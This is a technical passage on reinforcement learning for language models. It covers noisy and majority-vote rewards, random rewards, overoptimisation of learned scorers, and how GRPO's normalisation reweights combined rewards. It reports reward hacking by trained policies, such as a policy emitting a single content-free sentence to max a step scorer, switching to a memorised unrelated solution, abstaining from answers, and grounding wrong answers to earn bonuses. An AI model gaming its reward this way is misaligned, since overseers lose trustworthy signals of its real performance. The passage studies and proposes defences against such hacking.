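If 30% of the rewards are flipped at random, a correct response earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. In the earlier group of eight with two correct responses, the mean-centred advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 become +0.30 and −0.10 on average. Every advantage shrinks to 40% of its value, so the expected update keeps its direction and 40% of its length. This factor is 1 minus twice the flip rate, which here equals Youden's index. The result is exact only without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Each actual update is also noisier, so a larger batch is needed to average out the noise.

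Wilson and colleagues then flipped the same share of labels, but chose those of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. They measured the corrected cosine with the true update on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The random figure for 30% is too noisy for a reliable interval, but the contrast is large. The rule makes the same mistake on every prompt, so its errors add up, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the true direction.

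Rewards that favor one kind of response everywhere also fell short, though by much less. An off-the-shelf reward model reached 0.982, about 11 degrees from the true direction. A confidence reward, self-certainty, reached 0.902, or 0.969 after correcting for response length. On the two Llama models, the length-corrected figure was only 0.76 to 0.79. The reward model's errors were slightly more aligned with one another (0.054) than the length rule's (0.042 to 0.048), yet the reward model did far better. The damage therefore depends on how large the errors are and how much of them points away from the true update, as well as on how aligned they are with one another.

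In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested the effect of shared mistakes in a setting small enough to compute every probability. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of what the checker accepted. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, that share fell to 2.5% after training. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the final share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs. With GRPO and groups of eight, the shared wrong answer gained 66 percentage points.

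The checker's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, was the same throughout. Training makes a wrong answer more likely on problems where the checker accepts it and less likely on problems where the checker rejects it, and shared parameters carry both effects to other problems. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the result no longer depended on whether problems shared the same wrong answer. Their model is tiny, and at high learning rates even unshared wrong answers became more likely, so only the comparison between shared and unshared wrong answers is robust.

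### Where true labels still win

The agreement Wilson and colleagues found holds only for one update at a time. Their two runs used the same prompts at every step and had nearly the same training accuracy for 15 steps. But on all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority of 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap at step 10, so noise within a batch is unlikely to be the cause.

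The effect of wrong votes also shows in the training curves. The gap between the self-awarded reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the vote run but stayed at about 0.10 in the true-label run. The policy was becoming increasingly likely to give its wrong majority answers, even though most of each update was in the right direction.

The training evidence is limited to one model and about 20 steps, and part of the comparison used two runs per reward. Wilson and colleagues also compared raw gradients, but they trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's gradient and can change the direction of the step.

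They found that, at step 20, labels from the starting model were almost as accurate as fresh ones (correct on 33% of prompts, against 35%) but delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. This appears to conflict with Shafayat and colleagues' results, in which runs with frozen votes were more stable. Both results can hold, because fresh labels may give better updates early on while also allowing the policy to change its own target later.

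### Does the account explain late collapse?

The account describes the end of the collapse well, because the policy that answered 1 to every question is an extreme case of shared error. It is less clear whether the account explains how the collapse begins.

Between steps 3 and 11, Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.030 between errors from different steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true gradients. The errors were building up slightly faster than a random walk, but too slowly to cause a collapse. If every step's error were 24% as long as the true update, as at step 20, and these cosines stayed constant, the accumulated error after 500 steps would be only about 7% as long as the accumulated true update. Training would collapse only if the errors became much more aligned or the true signal faded. The measurements stop long before the point where Shafayat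 and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

Li and colleagues' analysis suggests how the change could happen. Roughly, a wrong answer spreads if the share of its probability that lies on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the policy's average pass rate. With a fixed checker, the set of those prompts never changes. With majority voting, the set grows whenever the answer becomes the majority on another question. Other questions could therefore lower the probability of an answer such as 1 at first and raise it later. This would explain a long improvement followed by a collapse, but it remains a conjecture until someone measures how errors align throughout a run.

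Wilson et al. also expect errors to accumulate when training repeats the same prompts. An experiment by He et al. tests this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes, always with 32 problems per batch. The model did not collapse with 32 problems, each seen 600 times, or with 128 problems, each seen 150 times. It did collapse with 512 problems, after at most 38 passes, and with 16,384 problems, within about 1.2 passes. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same with three random seeds. Repetition alone therefore does not cause the collapse.

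Loss of the training signal may protect small sets, in line with Shafayat and colleagues' suggestion. The policy's answers to the 32 problems soon agreed, after which the errors on them could no longer grow. He and colleagues instead propose that a small set changes the model only locally. The KL divergence from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, but the difference is modest given that one run was stable and the other collapsed. Small sets are not always safe, since accuracy fell to zero in the earlier run on 30 AIME problems.

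### Gains from problems with wrong labels

He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer at the start was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. A few votes were right in the early steps, but none were after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, and training did not collapse.

Cancellation between errors cannot fully explain the gains, because a batch of 32 is too small for the shared signal to dominate and the same errors returned at every step. The gains more likely came from habits that wrong and right labels both reward, such as finishing the solution and stating a clear answer. In a related experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems, rewarding confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Those two were probably easy to correct,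 since they had also improved when the model trained on them directly.

Models vary widely in how much mislabelling they tolerate. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels replaced, but Llama models deteriorated once 50% were replaced. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising answers. Wilson and colleagues found that the shared part of the true signal needs about 66 prompts to dominate in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with 37 to 43 in the Qwen3 models, which may explain a small part of the difference.

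### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with rewards that carried no information about correctness. Each response received a 1 or 0 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when rewards were based on correct labels. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy by 24.1 points. Most models outside the Qwen family gained little from random or wrong-label rewards, or got worse.

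Shao and colleagues point to a habit that the model already had. Coherent label errors do not explain the result, because a random reward has no expected direction. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code, and 60.9% of those solutions were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Forcing every answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 percentage points without any training.

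Random rewards can strengthen a policy's existing habits, which the 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes to clipping. Clipping caps each token's rise in probability in proportion to its old probability, so a token at 0.80 can gain eight times as much as one at 0.10. This could favor what the policy already tends to write. In the original experiments, accuracy improved with clipping, but rose or fell by chance without it.

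Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. The same model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it, and clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, so a small bias in a constant direction could still outweigh it. At a ratio of exactly 17, the two would be about equal after averaging over about 290 independent responses, and each of their batches had 2,048. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports large gains with clipping disabled, but its rewards are not random because they favor particular formats and lengths.

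Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found no meaningful improvement from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. Shao and colleagues' own results also fit this explanation. On AIME 2025, a test released after the models' training data ended, rewards other than true labels changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that appear to switch the model towards memorised answers. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model began answering them correctly during training, which assumes part of its conclusion.

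The contamination and clipping explanations are compatible, since clipping could be what brings out the memorised answers. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards can help without either, and that strong models benefit more. In their experiments, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved under random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. But they also report signs of contamination in the Llama model's base and teacher, so the comparison does not rule contamination out. Their mathematical argument explains why strong models might train more steadily, but not why they would improve. In a group of 16 responses with 12 correct, true rewards give the correct ones a total advantage of 3 before scaling. Random rewards reduce this by an expected 3, leaving an expected advantage of zero, and the result is zero whatever the model's strength.

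Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that some reported gains are measured against a baseline that better prompting alone would have raised. The 15-point gain from adding one sentence about Python to the prompt supports this. On current evidence, contamination best explains why the gains mostly disappear on new problems. The role of clipping is unsettled because experiments have given conflicting results.

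Random rewards also help test what causes collapse, because a policy cannot exploit a reward assigned by coin toss. When Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model with random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply, an optimisation breakdown that involved no reward hacking.

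## Rewarding reasoning with a learned scorer

Developers who want to reward sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer usually score the reasoning with another neural network, because ordinary programs cannot judge an argument written in everyday language.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Some of these models estimate the chance that the solution will end in a correct answer, and others look for the first mistake. The version of GRPO described earlier needs one reward per response, so developers combine the step scores, for example by taking the last or lowest score. A rubric grader is a general-purpose language model that reads the whole solution and marks it against written criteria. It doesn't require expensive training examples in which people have marked every step.

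Like programmed checks, learned scorers have loopholes that a policy can find. Engineers can't look for these loopholes by reading code, because the scoring rule is spread over millions or billions of parameters. A scorer is least reliable on text unlike its training data, and optimisation tends to move the policy towards such text.

### The overoptimisation curve

Before RLVR became common, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem in general-purpose language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they studied how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before quality falls. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.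 They then trained a policy against each proxy using PPO and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was close to

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. By this formula, the gold score peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and is back at its starting level at log d = a/b. The second value of d is 2.72 times the first, so the whole gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

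Larger proxies had a smaller b, which postpones the decline. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses that drift from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

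*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments varied the number of preference pairs but produced no explicit law for its effect.

### Two step scorers on competition problems

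In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether process reward models can withstand the same pressure. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. One run used the last-step score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of eventual success. The other used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error.

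| Scorer | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | From about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Near zero throughout, with a peak of 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed solutions |
| Qwen, 7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% | One sentence with no mathematics |

The sentence in the second run was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A response that makes no mathematical claims contains no mathematical errors, so even its lowest step score can be perfect.

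Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They took the trained policy's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, which were not in its training set, and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The mean reward was 0.246 for the starting policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's solutions and 0.472 for the reworded versions. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or about 43%.

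The other 57% of the gain may come from content that the scorer favours whether or not it is right, rather than from better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero. The 43% estimate assumes that rewording does not itself lower scores. In a separate test on a larger Skywork model, rewording lowered scores by an average of only 0.02, so this effect probably explains little of the drop.

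The Skywork run shows that a learned reward can rise about eightfold with almost no gain in accuracy. Accuracy did not collapse, but it had little room to fall because the policy could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. Testing whether the same pressure destroys a model's ability to solve problems would require a model that starts with more of that ability.

The Qwen run clearly shows entropy collapse (often called mode collapse when a policy settles on one output), followed by signal loss. Accuracy also fell to zero, but from only a few percent. The optimisation worked in the sense that the policy found the highest possible reward.

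An earlier test had made the Qwen scorer look safer. Tiwari and colleagues searched for token strings that raised the scores of flawed solutions. One 100-token string raised the smaller Skywork model's average score for such solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and it also worked on problems not used in the search. The search found no string that worked on the Qwen scorer, yet the policy exploited that scorer within 100 training steps. The search could only add tokens to a solution and left its errors in place, whereas the policy could omit every step that might be wrong.

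### A rubric grader that rewarded filler

A run with a more capable policy did end in a correctness collapse. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems using GRPO. The only reward was a score from GPT-OSS-20B, which received each problem, a reference solution and the policy's response. It gave 1 for a fully correct solution, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with fatal errors.

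Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Responses then grew much longer, and accuracy fell to 29.6% by about step 600. Within the next 100 steps it fell to 2.4%, while the reward climbed towards its maximum of 1.0. The 14-point loss between steps 300 and 600 suggests that the decline was well under way before the crash, although Tan and colleagues describe this middle phase as stagnation.

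They examined the collapsed model's responses to a few problems. One problem was to find every positive integer n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1. In all three responses, the model began sensibly, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens it switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave that exercise's answer, 2. The untrained model had solved the original problem in all three attempts. The collapsed model still solved an easier problem all three times, so it had not lost all its mathematical ability. When it got stuck, it apparently switched to a neat solution of the kind the grader marks highly.

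The grader's mark matched the majority of three human annotators on 91.2% of 500 responses from the untrained model to MATH-500 problems. Training produced very different responses, to which that agreement rate does not necessarily apply.

Tan and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain the crash. If an overlong wrong response receives a high score, it can have a positive advantage, which makes similar responses more common in the next round. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. A related experiment, in which they kept an ordinary reward for correct answers and added a second advantage for length, gives it some support. Accuracy peaked at 43.1% and ended at 1.7% when wrong responses could also earn the length advantage, but ended at 40.5% when only correct responses could.

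Their remedy uses the rubric only to rank responses whose final answers are correct. It reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for a reward based on the final answer alone. The remedy requires an answer key, so it can't be used for tasks where the learned scorer is the only source of reward.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Similar failures can occur without a learned scorer if the reward measures only surface features of good work. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 16 types of yes-or-no legal question, using a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The prompt told the model to end with its answer, but the reward did not depend on whether it did.

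| Measure on 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell because the model mostly stopped giving answers. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and argue that a policy loses no reward under their formula by never giving an answer. But training also limited responses to 256 tokens, and by the end the average response reached that limit. Since the answer had to come last, many responses may have been cut off before they reached it. Sahoo and Shenk cannot separate the two explanations, but testing the trained model with a higher limit would help.

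Either way, this is reward hacking, and a user would see correctness collapse. The evidence that the model forgot any law is weaker. The 65.7% in the table is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the 20.0% is based on only five answers. The study also used a single training run, and accuracy before training was no better than guessing.

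### How one inflated score changes a whole group

Under GRPO, an exploit also changes the advantages of the other responses in its group. Suppose a scorer gives four responses 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.071, so the response that scored 0.6 has an advantage of +1.41. If the last response instead exploits the scorer and gets 1.0, the mean rises to 0.65 and the standard deviation to 0.206, and the advantage of the response that scored 0.6 falls to −0.24.

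| Response | Honest scores | Advantage | With one exploit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | +1.41 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.73 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.73 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | −1.41 | 1.0 | +1.70 |

Training now discourages the response it would otherwise have reinforced most. Reducing the exploit's advantage afterwards does not fix this, because the inflated score remains in the mean. Multiplying the exploit's advantage of +1.70 by 0.1 reduces it to +0.17, but the first response's advantage is still −0.24.

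*STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces the influence of a suspicious score before computing the baseline. Each response gets a second score, and the difference between the two determines a reliability weight between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the weight stays at 1 until the training score exceeds the second score by 0.16, then falls exponentially, reaching 0.07 at a gap of 0.3.

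If the exploit in the example had a second score of 0.7, its weight would be 0.07 and the weighted mean of the group would be 0.54, so the first response, at 0.6, would again be above the baseline. STAR-GRPO uses a more robust average than the weighted mean, which further limits the effect of extreme scores. It also multiplies all the advantages in a group by the group's average reliability, so a group with many doubtful scores has less influence on the policy. No response can have an advantage larger in magnitude than its weight.

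Tian and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, where GPT-4o-mini scored responses from Qwen3-4B against a rubric. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite supplied the second score without seeing the rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a judge that had no role in training.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | 0.5640 | 0.5492 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.2706 | 0.3174 |
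| Gap between the two | 0.2935 | 0.2318 |

The independent score improved even though the training score was slightly lower, as expected if the method reduces hacking, but most of the gap remained. STAR-GRPO also had a second scorer that ordinary GRPO lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from applying the weights before normalisation.

The reward in their other experiment was exploitable because the software passed the policy's token numbers directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary. The reward model therefore effectively scored a different text from the one the policy wrote. Under GRPO, the reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6 and the average response reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. STAR-GRPO instead optimised the score of the correctly converted text, which rose from 3.1 to 4.9. Much of STAR-GRPO's success here probably comes from replacing the faulty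 reward.

The method depends on the two scores disagreeing. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both by the same amount, no test based on their difference can detect it. Two language models that both overrate confident, well-formatted text could give the same exploit a high score.

### What a KL penalty can limit

A KL penalty is the traditional defence against a flawed scorer. Moya and colleagues' bound shows that the penalty limits how much the probability of any kind of response can change, but it cannot favour correct responses over exploits.

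The penalty may also be too small to prevent an exploit. Suppose the starting model would write an exploit once in 10 billion attempts. A policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 23 from the starting model. If the exploit raises the reward by 0.5 and the objective is reward minus β times the divergence, always writing the exploit improves the objective whenever β is below about 0.02. The threshold differs under GRPO, which rescales the rewards and averages over tokens, but many runs use a β well below 0.02 or no penalty at all.

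Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more generally, a developer could get the same protection by stopping training at the right moment, but would need a trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop.

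Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a large average reward from a few responses with enormous errors, while the rest of its behaviour barely changes. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The policy could raise the share of responses with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which would add at least 1 to the average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Using errors above a million, it could also add at least 1 with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003. If the probability were e^(−t), a light tail, raising the share of errors above 1,000 to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 0.99.

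By exploiting ever more extreme errors, the policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. If true quality has a light tail, it stays close to the starting model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the KL penalty gets weaker.

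Two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. Even the highest-scoring text from a deliberate search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They suggest that ordinary overoptimisation, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, happens instead because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response, so the responses with the most inflated scores tend to be bad.

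This second explanation fits the recent runs better. Process reward models and rubric graders give scores between 0 and 1, and a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores, since no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7 (about 2.65), however large the reward. Finally, the policies in these runs came to exploit the scorer in most or all of their responses, whereas catastrophic Goodhart involves rare exploits and a tiny divergence from the reference policy.

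In the recent runs, a penalty of ordinary strength was often not enough. The token-number exploit succeeded with β = 0.001, and the legal model stopped answering with β = 0.02. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests using GRPO, a learned reward model and β = 0.01. The model's performance peaked, then declined by the third pass through the data. Tan and colleagues set β to zero, so the collapse they observed does not test the penalty.

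A low KL reading can also be misleading. At step 45 of 476, the divergence in the legal run was only 0.007, yet accuracy on 84 held-out questions had dropped from 50% to 33% in 30 steps. If 0.007 is an average per token, as in GRPO's usual estimate, a 200-token response has a total divergence of about 1.5. Moya and colleagues' bound then allows the probability of giving an answer to change by up to 85 percentage points.

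Umer and colleagues tried a penalty that adapts during training. Their reward model scores three aspects of each response, and a monitor checks whether the differences between responses become concentrated in one of them. If so, the method reduces that aspect's weight and increases the penalty coefficient β. With this control, performance stayed within about half a point of its peak through five passes. Without it, the model with the larger scorer finished 8.65 points lower. Because the control changes the weights and the penalty together, the experiment can't show how much the stronger penalty contributed.

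## Adding several rewards into one group score

A model trained only to give correct answers may write at great length, put its answer where the checking program cannot find it, or ignore its search tool. Developers therefore often add smaller rewards for format, brevity or good use of tools, and train on a weighted sum. Under GRPO, the weights match the rewards' relative influence only in some groups, so brevity with a weight of 0.01 does not always matter a hundredth as much as correctness with a weight of 1.

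### What normalisation does to the weights

Suppose a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and each response can also receive a length bonus of up to 0.03. In the first group below, all four responses are wrong and differ only in their bonuses. In the second group, the response without a bonus is correct.

| Response | All wrong: reward | GRPO advantage | Minus mean only | One correct: reward | GRPO advantage | Minus mean only |
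|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | −1.34 | −0.015 | 1.00 | +1.73 | +0.735 |
| Second | 0.01 | −0.45 | −0.005 | 0.01 | −0.60 | −0.255 |
| Third | 0.02 | +0.45 | +0.005 | 0.02 | −0.58 | −0.245 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | +1.34 | +0.015 | 0.03 | −0.55 | −0.235 |

In the second group, correctness dominates as intended. In the first, the standard deviation is only 0.011, and dividing by it gives the largest bonus an advantage not far below that of a correct answer. The same difference in bonus counts 38 times as much as in the second group. Dividing every bonus by 100 changes nothing, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. (The tiny constant that some software adds to the standard deviation matters only when the bonuses are about as small.)

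Dr. GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a difference in bonus has the same effect in both groups. Dividing the bonuses by 100 then makes the advantages in the all-wrong group 100 times smaller.

For any number of rewards, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ (rᵢₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(total reward),

where wₖ is the weight of reward k. As *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out, the weights keep their ratios in the numerator, while the denominator depends on how much each reward varies and on how the rewards vary together. A reward that is equal for every response in a group drops out of the numerator, however large its weight, and the denominator then rescales whatever is left. This also happens when every response is correct. *APR* (2026), which penalises redundant reasoning, avoids both cases by training only on groups that contain right and wrong answers.

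The rescaling can create a feedback loop. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) analyses training that penalises wrong answers for their length. All-wrong groups then push the policy strongly towards shorter responses, and if shorter responses solve fewer problems, more groups become all wrong. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to trigger a collapse. All-wrong groups can be common even when the policy is fairly accurate. If a policy always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, 30% of its groups are all wrong.

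Fractional rewards carry a similar risk. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, and in one version, the reward for an item was the share of responders who had named it. An item named by one responder out of 40 could get the same advantage as one named by all 40. In one run, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained successfully with the same scaling when the method also controlled length, so the paper treats the divergence as a worst case.

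Dropping the division is most useful when small differences in reward are mostly noise. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping it improved both quality and diversity when a learned model supplied noisy, tightly clustered scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact.

### Normalising each reward separately

Adding the rewards before normalising them also hides how many of them a response has earned. In a group of two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalises each reward within the group before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (2025) does the same to prevent the reward with the highest variance from dominating the sum.

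Separate normalisation suits tasks such as translation, where several qualities may matter about equally, but it is risky when correctness should come first. In the mixed group above, correctness contributes +1.73 to the first response and −0.58 to each of the others, while the bonuses contribute −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The combined advantages are +0.39, −1.02, −0.13 and +0.76, so the wrong answer with the largest bonus is reinforced more strongly than the correct one.

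### A search agent that earned more and answered worse

Verma describes a run in which accuracy diverged from the added rewards. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered questions by searching a fixed collection of Wikipedia passages. With correctness as the only reward, its accuracy levelled off around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Verma then trained it on the sum of five reward components.

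| Component | Effect on the reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Adds 0 to 1 | Overlap between the answer and the reference answer |
| Grounding | Adds | Overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of searches and turns |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Repeated or similar queries |
| Action validity | Subtracts | Malformed tool calls |

The last four terms don't depend on whether the answer is right. An agent that makes one tidy search and copies a wrong answer from the results earns the grounding reward and avoids most of the penalties.

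Verma sums up the run as a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, but the figures in the book show a less steady decline. At step 500, exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%, which Verma counts as real success. By step 1,000 it had dropped to about 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, when responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was probably not the underlying cause.

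According to Verma, the agent learned to search a lot and produce answers that looked well supported. But at step 1,000 it made only about one query per question, as the penalties on cost and redundancy would encourage. The grounding figure fits Verma's account better than the search count does.

The 6.9-point drop is also uncertain. Verma gives no sample size for the two averages, and many of the project's early evaluations used about 36 questions per benchmark. If each average covered six benchmarks of that size, two independent samples could differ by about 8 points by chance. Exact match is stricter than F1, so longer answers could have lowered the accuracy score even if they contained the right content.

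### Paying bonuses only for correct answers

Verma's remedy was to make the other four components depend on correctness:

R = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding − cost − redundancy − action penalty),

where each term in the last bracket has its own weight and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The multiplier F1 · σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If the bracket comes to 0.4, a completely wrong answer earned 0.4 under the old sum and earns nothing under the new one. Verma reports that the hacking stopped.

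The smooth multiplier is useful because it gives partly right answers graded scores. Verma says it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't matter here because GRPO never differentiates the reward. A problem remains when all four responses have an F1 of 0.1. Their rewards then differ only through the other components, and dividing by the standard deviation restores those small differences to full size. Verma had dropped that division earlier in the project, which would limit the problem if the later runs kept the setting.

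The gate removes both bonuses and penalties from wrong answers, so a wrong answer after 12 pointless searches scores the same as one after a single good search. The gate can also leave an agent that almost never succeeds with nothing to learn from. For agents that fill in web forms, Verma therefore recommends always applying penalties for unsafe or malformed actions and gating only extras such as efficiency.

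A gated length penalty has a smaller side effect. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out that wrong answers with zero reward lower the group's mean, so the penalty reduces the advantage of correct answers even when they are all the same length. Suppose two of four answers are correct, both are 400 tokens long, and the penalty is 0.001 per token. Their advantage over the mean falls from 0.5 to 0.3. In this case, dividing by the standard deviation gives both an advantage of +1, the same as without the penalty.

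### When one reward collapsed and several did not

Verma also tested the reward with parts removed. The agent rewarded only for F1 searched excessively and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run around step 600. Runs with several rewards did not collapse, even without the gate, though the ungated run did worse than the gated one. A run with a constant-weight gate also did not collapse, but it did worst of the variants that changed the reward's structure. The tests of individual components are incomplete. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not started.

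Verma's explanation is that different rewards rarely stop varying at the same time. When every response in a group has the same F1, an F1-only reward gives no signal, but differences in cost or grounding still do. This also caused the problem in the all-wrong group above, where the bonuses supplied the entire signal. The gate keeps this extra signal when all the answers are equally right and removes it when they are all completely wrong.

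Even so, a single reward does not always lead to collapse, since the first agent trained on correctness alone reached a plateau instead. It is also hard to reconcile the earlier five-component run, which collapsed, with the ungated run, which did not. One difference may be Clip-Cov, an entropy-control method that the later runs seem to have used by default.

Verma also tried normalising the five components separately in four runs, and none beat the gated sum. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory around step 213, so the runs are weak evidence against separate normalisation in general. Verma suggests that equal scaling diluted the correctness signal, as happens in the mixed group above.

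All these experiments used a small model and, as far as Verma reports, one run per configuration. Verma calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 16 runs per configuration. The final agent's average accuracy is also uncertain, since two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave 30.8% and 23.1%.

### Why the easier reward wins

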